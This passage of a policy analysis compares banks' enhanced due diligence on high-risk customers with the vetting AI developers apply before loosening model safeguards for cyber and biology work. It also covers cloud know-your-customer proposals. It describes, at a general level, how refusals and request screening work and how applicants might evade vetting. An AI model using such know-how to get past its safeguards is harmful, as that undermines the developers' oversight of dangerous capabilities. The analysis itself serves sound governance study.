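Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The emails from Pakistan and those demanding secrecy got more refusals, more non-replies and fewer offers of either kind. Emails from companies in the two countries with a reputation for corruption went unanswered more often than the baseline emails, but otherwise banks treated these companies much the same. Revenue made no significant difference. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk than they were.

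The draft concluded that banks generally do not discriminate between high-risk and low-risk customers, and ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) brought that conclusion to a wider audience. The published version is milder. Its abstract, reproduced in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk" and the effects as small. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks fall into routines, which would explain why they showed no more interest in $30 million of revenue than in $500,000.

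A bank might ignore an email because it looks suspicious or because nobody reads that inbox, so the lack of replies is hard to interpret. Before the experiment, the researchers sent the same banks a harmless question about serving international customers, and about 75% did not answer that either. They also tried to telephone 95 of the banks that had not answered and could not reach most of them. Most of the banks that did not reply probably never answer such emails from anyone.

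A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured a standard check, the identification of the beneficial owner. A bank that asked every company for the owner's passport would look insensitive to risk even though it was doing what the law requires. It might later have asked the Bangladeshi company about source of wealth and sent the file to a senior manager, but an email exchange about opening an account would not show that. The study is good evidence about how banks handle first enquiries but weaker evidence about enhanced due diligence.

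According to the draft, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. This is worrying at any level of risk, because a bank that identifies the wrong person can investigate that person's wealth carefully and still learn nothing about the customer.

### What supervisors found in customer files

Supervisors can demand a bank's file, so they can see what it did after the first email. The most detailed recent review is the FCA's *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024). It is a useful test because UK law gives firms less choice over how they treat politically exposed persons (PEPs) than over most other customers. FATF makes three measures compulsory for foreign PEPs. UK law also requires them for all domestic PEPs, and for the family and close associates of both groups. Since January 2024, UK firms have had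 to start by assuming that a domestic PEP is less risky than a foreign one, and to apply the measures less extensively if no other risk factor is present, but they may not skip any of them.

The FCA examined the policies of 15 firms, which together held about 60% of the UK market for main current accounts. It then read 40 customer files at five of those firms, 30 for people with UK political connections and ten for foreign politically exposed persons.

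| Measure | Firms with weak arrangements, of 15 | Problems in the 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| Source of funds and source of wealth | 2 | One firm lacked adequate evidence in four of its eight files; another did too little for two high-risk customers |
| Senior management approval | More than half | Two firms had no evidence of approval in three files; a third firm had faults in three more |
| Monitoring of transactions | 6 | One firm had too little evidence in five cases; on two files, a firm had no evidence of comparing payments with expected activity |
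| Keeping the file up to date | 4 | One firm lacked adequate evidence of its checks in four files |

Approval was missing or faulty in six of the 40 files (15%). That is a lot for a measure that takes one signature, though a missing record does not prove that nobody approved the customer. The figure does not represent UK banking as a whole, because the files came from only five firms, which the FCA had chosen to include both likely good and likely bad performers.

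The review also suggests that some firms distinguish between customers more than others. Most firms reviewed riskier politicians every year and other politicians every two or three years. But one firm automatically rated every politically exposed person high-risk, and another rated them low-risk mainly because they were in the UK and its own products were low-risk. A third applied the same transaction monitoring to all its customers. Even where a firm varied its ratings, they were often hard to follow. In one file, the customer's rating went from low to high and back without a clear explanation.

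The FCA carried out a broader review in 2025 and published the results on 8 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings in relation to firms' customer due diligence processes* (2026). It covered wholesale banks, asset managers, crowdfunding platforms, non-bank lenders and firms that sell contracts for difference, a way of betting on prices. The FCA's *Firms' customer due diligence processes and controls* reports that most firms did more checks on higher-risk customers and reviewed them more often. But some could not show which enhanced measures they had taken, and in some cases there was little evidence that they treated high-risk customers differently from low-risk ones. Some had not recorded why the customer wanted the relationship. The FCA did not publish the number of firms or files, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

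Firms elsewhere also struggle to establish customers' source of wealth. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *2025 financial crime examination feedback* lists insufficient source-of-wealth information and overdue reviews among the most common or serious problems. Guernsey's regulator examined 47 private wealth firms in 2019, according to RegAlert's *Source of Funds and Source of Wealth in Private Wealth Management* (2020). Most collected information when they took on a customer, but six had not corroborated it according to risk, and had to fix their procedures or faced referral for enforcement. Singapore's penalties in 2025 concerned a similar failure to test the information collected.

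Practice has probably improved somewhat since 2011, when findings were worse, but the supervisors' reviews can't measure the improvement. They covered different firms each time, and most of the files in the 2024 review belonged to people whom the law presumes to be lower-risk. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, reported that over half the UK banks it visited had failed to apply meaningful enhanced due diligence in higher-risk situations. Around a third dismissed serious allegations about customers without adequate review. Some staff explained that a customer was "very nice", according to a 2021 draft by Findley and colleagues. By 2014 the FCA had visited 21 smaller banks and found that some used enhanced due diligence effectively, with private banks generally doing better than the rest.

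### Intrusive questions and closed accounts

Parliament ordered the 2024 review because its members had complained about their own banks. They said firms demanded a lot of information about their income and wealth, and refused services to them or their relatives. The FCA wrote to more than 1,000 politically exposed persons in the UK and received 65 replies, mainly from parliamentarians. A few reported good experiences. The most common complaints were about excessive requests, which sometimes caused delays, and about applications rejected or accounts closed with little or no explanation. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a letter, so the replies can't establish how common these problems are.

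Some of the people who faced these checks should not have. Seven of the 15 firms defined politically exposed persons, or their relatives and associates, more widely than the FCA expected. Their definitions included officials of international sports bodies, board members of government-funded charities, and aunts and uncles. Other firms treated people as politically exposed for too long. The law requires enhanced due diligence for at least 12 months after a politician leaves office, but one firm continued it for a further four years. Two had policies of never reconsidering the status of certain former office-holders, such as heads of government.

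The files contained few excessive requests. In the worst example, a firm contacted a long-standing customer several times, and then the customer's employer, even though it had already established the customer's wealth and expected salary. The low number of excessive requests does not necessarily contradict the complaints, because the 15 firms had about 19,200 customers with UK political connections. If even one in 40 had a similar experience, that would be around 480 people.

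The FCA also counted rejections and closures between July 2022 and June 2023:

| | UK politically exposed persons | Their relatives and close associates |
|---|---|---|
| Customers at the 15 firms | 8,234 | 10,989 |
| Applications rejected | 34 | 42 |
| Existing relationships ended | 21 | 25 |
| Rejected or ended, as a share of customers | About 0.7% | About 0.6% |

One firm made about two thirds of these decisions. All the firms attributed them to concerns about financial crime, not to political status, and the FCA found nothing in the files it read to contradict this.

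The percentages probably make rejection look rarer than it is, because they compare rejected applicants with existing customers. The review does not give the number of applications, but if only 340 politicians applied for accounts that year, the 34 rejections would mean that one in ten were rejected. "Financial crime" also covers customers who did not supply information a firm requested, so a member of parliament who stopped answering questions they thought unreasonable would count as a financial crime rejection. Some firms outside the 15 were temporarily refusing all politically exposed persons while they repaired their controls.

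Five of the 15 firms had poor procedures for telling customers about a rejection or closure. One used a template letter saying it could not tell customers why it had closed their accounts. Sometimes a bank cannot give a reason, because it is not allowed to reveal that it has reported a suspicion to the authorities. But a bank that uses a template sends the same letter to customers whose only fault was a missing document, which they could easily have supplied.

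Refusing risky customers can also work against the purpose of the checks. *Preventing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a World Bank guide, quotes an earlier World Bank warning that such refusals push higher-risk transactions into informal channels, where they are harder to monitor.

### What counts as proportionate

The FCA replaced its guidance on politically exposed persons in July 2025. Under the new version, *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025), the compulsory measures still apply to all of them, but a firm can make the measures much lighter where the risk is lower.

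Suppose an opposition member of parliament wants a savings account. The bank can learn her salary from public sources, and her entry in the register of interests may explain the rest of her wealth. If the deposit comes from her account at another bank, that may be enough to establish the source of funds. The bank needs to question her only if something looks inconsistent. A less senior manager can approve the account, provided they still have real authority to decide and they record the decision. The bank could then review the file only when she asks for another product or some of the information in it needs updating.

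If a minister in a foreign government awards mining licenses and lives far beyond his salary, the bank should look harder at where his wealth came from, obtain approval at a more senior level and review the relationship more often.

A firm should not refuse or drop customers merely because they belong to a high-risk category. It may refuse or drop a customer if, after gathering and assessing the relevant information, it concludes that it cannot manage the risk. It must do so if it cannot apply the required measures, for example because the customer will not answer its questions. Most disputes will therefore be about whether those questions were reasonable. A customer who thinks they were not can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service (FCA, 2024).

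Many respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for more examples of lighter checks. The FCA declined, saying its guidance was already as detailed as principles-based guidance could be. This was a missed opportunity, because nine of the 15 firms in the FCA's own review had no practical guidance for staff on what a lower level of enhanced due diligence involves. Employees who aren't sure how little is enough will probably ask for everything, since a missing document might lead to a fine and an unnecessary request leads at worst to a complaint. Even deciding who counts as a politically exposed person is difficult. The FCA's *Treatment of politically exposed persons* (2025) records that the FCA had to reissue the guidance eight days after publishing it, to add an omitted clarification that non-executive board members of civil service departments do not count.

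FATF moved in the same direction in February 2025. It amended Recommendation 1, which says that measures should follow risk, by replacing "commensurate" with "proportionate". More importantly, countries should now allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. Before, they could choose whether to allow them. Supervisors should also take account of what firms have already done to reduce risk, so that firms do not feel pressed to do more than the rules require. The measures for foreign politically exposed persons are still compulsory.

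Excessive checks burden banks too, though it is hard to find a figure for what enhanced due diligence costs separately from other compliance work. The FCA describes the burden as lost opportunity, because staff examining a harmless politician are not examining someone riskier. By a rough calculation, the 15 firms would need about 30 full-time employees between them to give each of the 19,200 politically connected customers a three-hour review every year. Reviewing everyone every three years would cut that to about ten. That saving is small for firms of this size, so the better argument for lighter checks on low-risk politicians is that they spare customers trouble.

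## What AI developers ask of organizations that want elevated access

Banks start from measures that legislators and supervisors have written, while AI developers have mostly written their own and revise them often. OpenAI and Anthropic both reorganized their cybersecurity programs in the second half of 2026. By December, each also ran a biology program, and Google had a cybersecurity program.

### Why developers withhold models and settings

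A defender and an attacker can send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may own the code and want to fix it, or may want to break into a system that runs it. If the developer blocks the request, it stops defenders as well as attackers.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate software that screens requests and can block them or send them to another model. Both safeguards also affect legitimate work, and many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Elevated access means that the developer loosens some of these safeguards for people it has vetted.

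Sometimes the public and restricted versions of a model differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is public and Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that they are the same model. Fable will look for vulnerabilities, but if a user asks it to write an exploit (a program that uses a vulnerability to break in), Anthropic redirects the request to one of its Opus models.

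OpenAI also trains specialized models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with the looser settings of OpenAI's lower access tier. The lower tier therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work.

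Developers also want to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this gave them time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for a "defender's window".

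### How an organization applies to OpenAI

OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on several general models for defensive work such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red also covers attacks that a system's owner has authorized, such as penetration tests. Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

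An organization applies through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, where it identifies itself, names the person submitting the form, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it intends to use the access. It also states whether it is a government body or working for one. The person submitting the form then shows a government-issued ID and provides basic business information.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what happens next:

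- Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, which resembles a bank's identification of a company;
- OpenAI carries out its own eligibility and suitability checks;
- OpenAI confirms which tier, users and models it has approved;
- the organization's administrator switches the access on for particular employees or projects.

When deciding whether to grant access, OpenAI considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It does not explain on its program pages how it weighs these factors or who makes the decision. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

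Verification can also approve applicants by mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) said the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those numbers were a goal, and the program pages do not state how many applicants OpenAI has admitted or refused.

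### What the organization promises

The contract terms attached to the form, which OpenAI published under the program's earlier name, put most of the duties on the customer.

The employee who signs declares that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry. They also confirm that they have authority to sign and have obtained any internal approvals the organization needs. The organization, however, warrants that the answers are correct "in all respects", so an honest mistake could put it in breach even if the employee's declaration was true.

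The organization must also report material changes to its answers for as long as it uses the program. The sentence on breach is broader and covers failure to report in writing that "any information" in the form has changed. An organization would therefore be wise to tell OpenAI even when its contact person leaves.

OpenAI allows only legitimate, defensive and authorized security work. Its prohibitions include unauthorized access, credential theft, destructive software and help for sanctioned entities. For example, a hospital's security team with the right access tier could have the model build an exploit and try it on the hospital's own server to check whether a patch worked. The team would need a supplier's permission to try the same exploit on the supplier's server.

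OpenAI ties access to named credentials, which are the organization's ID, its API keys (the codes its software uses to reach the model) and the users OpenAI has approved. The organization may give access only to staff who need it, and is responsible for everything they do with it. It may not share the credentials or capabilities with anyone else, or sell them, without OpenAI's written consent. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI immediately.

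OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary for safety or its business, at its sole discretion. It may suspend or end access without a refund, or require more documents before letting the customer continue.

The indemnity could be the customer's most expensive promise. If an employee uses the access to break into another company and that company sues OpenAI, the customer must pay OpenAI's resulting costs. The main services agreement limits the customer's liability, but those limits do not apply to the indemnity, so a small firm could owe more than it is worth. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from agreeing to indemnify OpenAI.

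Government users have additional terms. Their work must support an approved government mission, a government computer environment, or infrastructure that the government has validated as protected. Contractors may use the access only for that work, so a defense contractor could use it to protect an agency's network but not the contractor's own payroll system. OpenAI announced in April that it would extend the program to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

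### Anthropic's tiers and the evidence for them

Anthropic is more specific about what an applicant has to prove. Since October 2026 its security program has had three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
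| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

For Defense Access, an applicant verifies its identity, describes its security work and accepts the terms. Organizations also attest that they have basic security controls. Red Team Access requires stronger controls, including background checks, and evidence that varies by type of applicant. A company with its own team of testers must show that it runs a real security program, for instance with a current security certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for a year. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence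 of skill, such as the testers' certifications.

A firm that tests other companies' systems needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalog. A smaller firm without this evidence can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, has at least two certified testers, and can show a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

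Anthropic wants links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Banks call such independent checks corroboration, and Barclays skipped this step when it accepted WealthTek's description of itself.

Approval covers only work on the organization's own systems. To use the model for clients, a firm needs separate approval for each service, and an officer of the firm has to sign off. Clients may receive finished work but may not prompt the model themselves. OpenAI likewise limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and directs firms that serve outside customers to a separate partner program.

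By default, Anthropic keeps data on how members use the models so that it can monitor for misuse, and people review the warnings its software raises. Some organizations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October, gave reasons Anthropic might refuse an organization. The company considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and whether the capabilities might end up elsewhere. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier without a new approval for the models they already use. Neither version gives the number of members or identifies who at Anthropic decides.

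### Google's partners

Google has offered its specialized security models to a smaller group. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in July that would offer Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, through its code repair tool, CodeMender. The later Fairwind Program gives certain partners a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* gives the same reason as the other developers, which is that early access lets trusted defenders harden their systems before attackers catch up.

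According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company uses "governance standards and due diligence checks" to make sure partners use the program only for defense and research. That wording could cover anything from a company register search to a visit to the partner's office.

### Biology programs

In biology, the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug development requests on its Fable models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals Mythos 5.1 with those restrictions loosened and the others left in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and has enrolled the first participants, but did not say how many when it announced them.

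OpenAI has separate access routes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. For the general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. A children's hospital that wants to study a childhood virus would easily meet this requirement, while a marketing company with the same request would need to explain how the research fits its mission.

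The contract terms resemble those for cybersecurity, including the warranty and the indemnity, but add promises about the institution's staff. The institution should have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must tell OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These promises matter because a check on a respectable institution would miss a single dangerous employee.

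OpenAI's *Request access* also requires GPT-Rosalind applicants to show that their research has a "clear public benefit". Banks check whether a customer's money is legitimate, but they don't require its business to benefit the public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible organizations with a business agreement can apply, and academic labs at US universities have their own plan. As with Daybreak, a subscription does not include access.

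### The US government's part in 2026

In 2026, the US government also influenced who could use the strongest models. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

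On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Those actions concerned whole models, but the government also works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access. In bank supervision, by contrast, officials mostly read customer files after the bank has decided. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it, and the company said it was working with the government to extend access to more organizations in the US and abroad.

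### Who gets left out

Critics can argue that these gates favor organizations that already look established. Suppose two experienced penetration testers leave a large firm and start their own. They have certifications and a satisfied client, but they registered the new firm only eight months ago and it has no accreditation. Under Anthropic's published criteria, they would have to wait another four months to apply for Red Team Access as a smaller firm. They could get Defense Access in the meantime, but it does not cover penetration testing. OpenAI publishes less about its requirements for Daybreak Red, so they could not tell in advance whether OpenAI would accept them.

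Neither company lets individuals, including independent researchers, apply for its higher tiers. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets looser safeguards on some models, but not on the recent GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies as the first members, none of them small. Eight are large financial firms such as Citi and JPMorgan Chase, and the rest are technology and security companies. The list may reflect whom OpenAI approached first more than whom it would refuse. Without figures on applications and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether small organizations are refused more often.

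*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but eight or nine, depending on how the terms were read, had no clearly established way for a researcher to go from receiving an award to using the AI without an institution's involvement. Six did not state how long access would last, and five to seven did not state who was liable. Not all of these programs control access to dangerous capabilities, and Lavinda used AI models to classify the terms, so the figures are only a rough guide to the security and biology programs.

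The argument about power is that a few companies decide, at their own discretion, who may use the best tools for attack and defense. These companies also sell security products, such as Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security, so a rival security company may need a competitor's permission to use the model its own product depends on. Government involvement adds a check on the developer, but it also gives one country a say in whether a foreign electric utility can use the model to test its own grid.

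OpenAI accepts part of this. It has said it doesn't think it's "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants objective criteria and more automated decisions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a move from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them, and contrasts it with Anthropic's. Automated decisions might help the two testers if they are based on the testers' skills, but not if they are based on the same signs of an established business.

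Anthropic's main answer is that many defenders don't need direct access, which it considers the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model toward harm. A hospital that uses a security product built on Mythos can receive a patch without being able to ask for an exploit. This should work well for a hospital that wants its software fixed, but it is less useful to the testers, whose job is to attack the hospital's system to find weaknesses.

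Both companies also offer financial support. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. This helps a water utility that could pass the checks but cannot afford the model or the staff to use it, though a defender who cannot pass the checks still needs another way to get access.

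### The programs and the four bank measures

In the table, "counterpart" means that the developer publicly describes a measure similar to the bank's, and "absent" means that its published requirements do not include one. "Undisclosed" is a weaker finding, because the developer may apply the measure privately or describe it somewhere less prominent. "Senior approval" means approval by the developer's own senior managers, not a signature from an officer of the applicant.

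| Program | Source of funds and source of wealth | Senior management approval | Information on purpose | Closer monitoring and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak, including government access | Absent | Undisclosed | Counterpart: intended use and security work | Counterpart for monitoring; schedule of reviews undisclosed |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Absent | Undisclosed | Counterpart: research that fits the institution's mission | Undisclosed, though the customer must report changes and misuse |
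| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Absent | Undisclosed | Counterpart: research with a clear public benefit | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Absent | Undisclosed | Counterpart: description of security work, with more detail for the top tier | Counterpart for monitoring; schedule of reviews undisclosed |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
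| Google Fairwind Program | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though Google limits use to defense and research | Undisclosed |

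## Whether source-of-wealth checks carry over to AI access

No developer with an elevated access program publishes a requirement to show source of wealth. The check makes sense for a bank because the money itself may come from crime. If the port director bought his villa with bribes, the bank is helping him launder them as soon as it accepts his deposit, even if he never uses the account again. Tracing the money tests directly for that harm. Even so, FATF leaves the check optional for most high-risk customers.

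An AI developer wouldn't want to be paid with the port director's bribes either, but it withholds a model because it worries that someone will use it to hack a hospital or make a pathogen. That harm comes after the developer grants access, and lawful money can pay for it. In both respects, misuse of a model is closer to terrorist financing than to money laundering.

The amount of money involved also matters less for AI access than for banking. A bank can concentrate on large sums because a larger deposit can launder more money, but a dangerous project that uses a model might cost less than a laptop.

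### Three applicants

A security company in Rotterdam could secretly be a front for a hostile state, seeking to write exploits and pass them to that state's intelligence service. If it had €20 million from a foreign investment fund financed from the state's budget, it would do better on a source-of-wealth check than many honest startups, because tax revenue is lawful money. The developer would want to know that a government is behind the fund because of the control this gives the government, not because of the money's origin.

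The check works better if the intelligence service hides behind a nominee, someone who holds the shares on its behalf. If the registered owner is a 29-year-old who has only worked as a waiter, comparing his earnings with €20 million would expose the arrangement. This is the best argument for keeping part of the bank's procedure, but the developer only has to ask whether the registered owner could have funded this company, and only when it doubts that he is the real owner.

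The second applicant is a parasite researcher at a small university. She has almost no savings, and her laboratory runs on a grant from a charity that has since closed. A bank-style inquiry would find either nothing to trace or a missing record, and neither would show whether she can work safely with a dangerous organism. She may not even be paying for access, because Anthropic's AI for Science program gives free credits to researchers selected on their application answers and a biosecurity assessment.

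The third applicant is a company that pays with stolen cards. The money does come from crime, and checking the payment helps because the cardholders' names don't match the applicant's. The company's source of wealth is irrelevant. The developer should check the payment before it switches on access, because a cardholder may not notice the charge for weeks.

The origin of wealth bears on later use for one kind of applicant, criminals who would use AI to commit more of the crimes that earned them the money. A ransomware gang might set up a security company with its victims' payments, and €2 million in cryptocurrency with no trading records would be a good reason to refuse the company access. But the gang could avoid this check by funding the company with a few thousand euros from an ordinary job.

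Checking every applicant's source of wealth could flag many harmless people and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 1,000 applicants are dangerous. Three of them fail the check, along with 99 of the 990 honest applicants (10%), who can't document their funding. The developer then has 102 failures to investigate, 99 of them harmless. The other seven dangerous applicants pass, and their clean reports may make the next reviewer less careful.

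### Proposals to check cloud customers

Researchers and officials have tried to adapt bank rules to computing, mostly for companies that rent out chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. "Know your customer" is the banking term for identifying customers and understanding their business. The cloud provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners, check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

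The scheme is modeled on bank rules, including enhanced due diligence, but its list of possible requirements leaves out source of wealth. The nearest item is a warning sign that applies when the source of the customer's capital or funding is unclear. The provider could then require an explanation or end access. That seems about right, because providers would ask where the money came from only when someone may be hiding.

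Egan and Heim also expected customers to split large projects into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers once split deposits to stay under $10,000. An attacker seeking elevated access may need only one approved account, so they can instead apply under five names and hope that one succeeds.

The US government made its own proposal in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under its proposal, US cloud providers would have:

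- collected each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses, and "means and source of payment";
- verified the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners;
- made sure that foreign resellers ran similar checks;
- reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

"Source of payment" most naturally means where the payment comes from, which is much narrower than how the customer became rich. Providers would not have had to verify accounts opened by or for Americans unless a foreign owner or buyer was involved, so a front with a convincing American nominee might have avoided the identity check. Some commenters on an earlier notice thought any such rule would fail because skilled attackers know how to get around identity checks. Others asked that providers be free to fit the checks to their own risks,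 and they largely got this.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The AI policy database AGORA lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which covered training reports and foreign resellers, in January 2025. The 2021 order, which covered identity checks, still appeared in a presidential notice extending the underlying national emergency (Federal Register, 2026). The government could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the rest of the proposal.

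The bureau has since taken a different approach. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The government did attach know-your-customer conditions to some individual export deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

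A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also adds together data centers that work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting work among them. It covers chips but not access to a developer's model, and the Rotterdam company might still pass if its links to the state don't include a foreign parent.

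Other proposed checks also leave out wealth. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing a customer's declared use of computing power with its line of business, so that unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory would raise a question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes checks on buyers of computing power in a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. Nobody has tested these schemes against real attackers, so their agreement is only weak evidence that leaving wealth out is safe.

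### Owners, funders and payers

Ownership is the most useful part of the financial inquiry. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever a company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from these regions had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that their governments could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

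A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but investors can avoid it by holding slightly less. An investor with 45% of the shares and the right to appoint the chief executive would control the company without reaching the limit. The US definition of a beneficial owner that Egan and Heim quote is wider, covering anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25%. A developer could use that definition to decide whom to investigate, and keep 50% as the threshold for automatic refusal.

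A funder can also direct an applicant's work without owning any of it. Suppose one laboratory gets 70% of its budget from a foreign health ministry that lets it choose its own research, while another gets 15% from a company that picks which systems it examines and sees every vulnerability first. The second arrangement is more worrying, but a rule based on the share of funding would wrongly treat the first as riskier. The developer should read the funding agreement to learn who chooses the work, who receives the results and whether the funder's staff will use the model.

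US developers have to follow sanctions law whether or not they think the screening works. Checking only the applicant's name could miss a subsidiary of a listed company. A US export rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but the government suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Ahead of its return, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) advised companies to check the ownership of their main business partners against the government's lists, and said universities must consider the rule when they review technology transfers. A newly formed front company would still pass these checks, because nobody has listed it yet.

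Requiring payment from an account in the applicant's own name, an optional measure for banks, would cost AI developers little. It would stop the company with the stolen cards. If a parent company or university pays instead, the developer can ask for proof of the connection. The measure doesn't work for free credits, and it works less well when the applicant buys access through a cloud company that handles the payment. The Rotterdam company would pass easily because it has its own bank account.

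### Evidence of competence and authority

An AI developer can check whether an applicant's history explains their request, much as a bank checks whether a customer's history explains their wealth. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose basing access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, organizational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse.

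Take the two penetration testers who started their own firm eight months ago. A hospital has hired them to attack its patient records system and report the weaknesses. The developer could:

- confirm their certifications with the body that issued them;
- contact their satisfied client, using details it has looked up itself;
- get the hospital's written permission, which should name the systems and the dates;
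- confirm that the person who signed it has authority over those systems, and that they don't belong to a supplier;
- check that the testers protect their own accounts with a second login step, keep records of who used the model and remove departing staff promptly.

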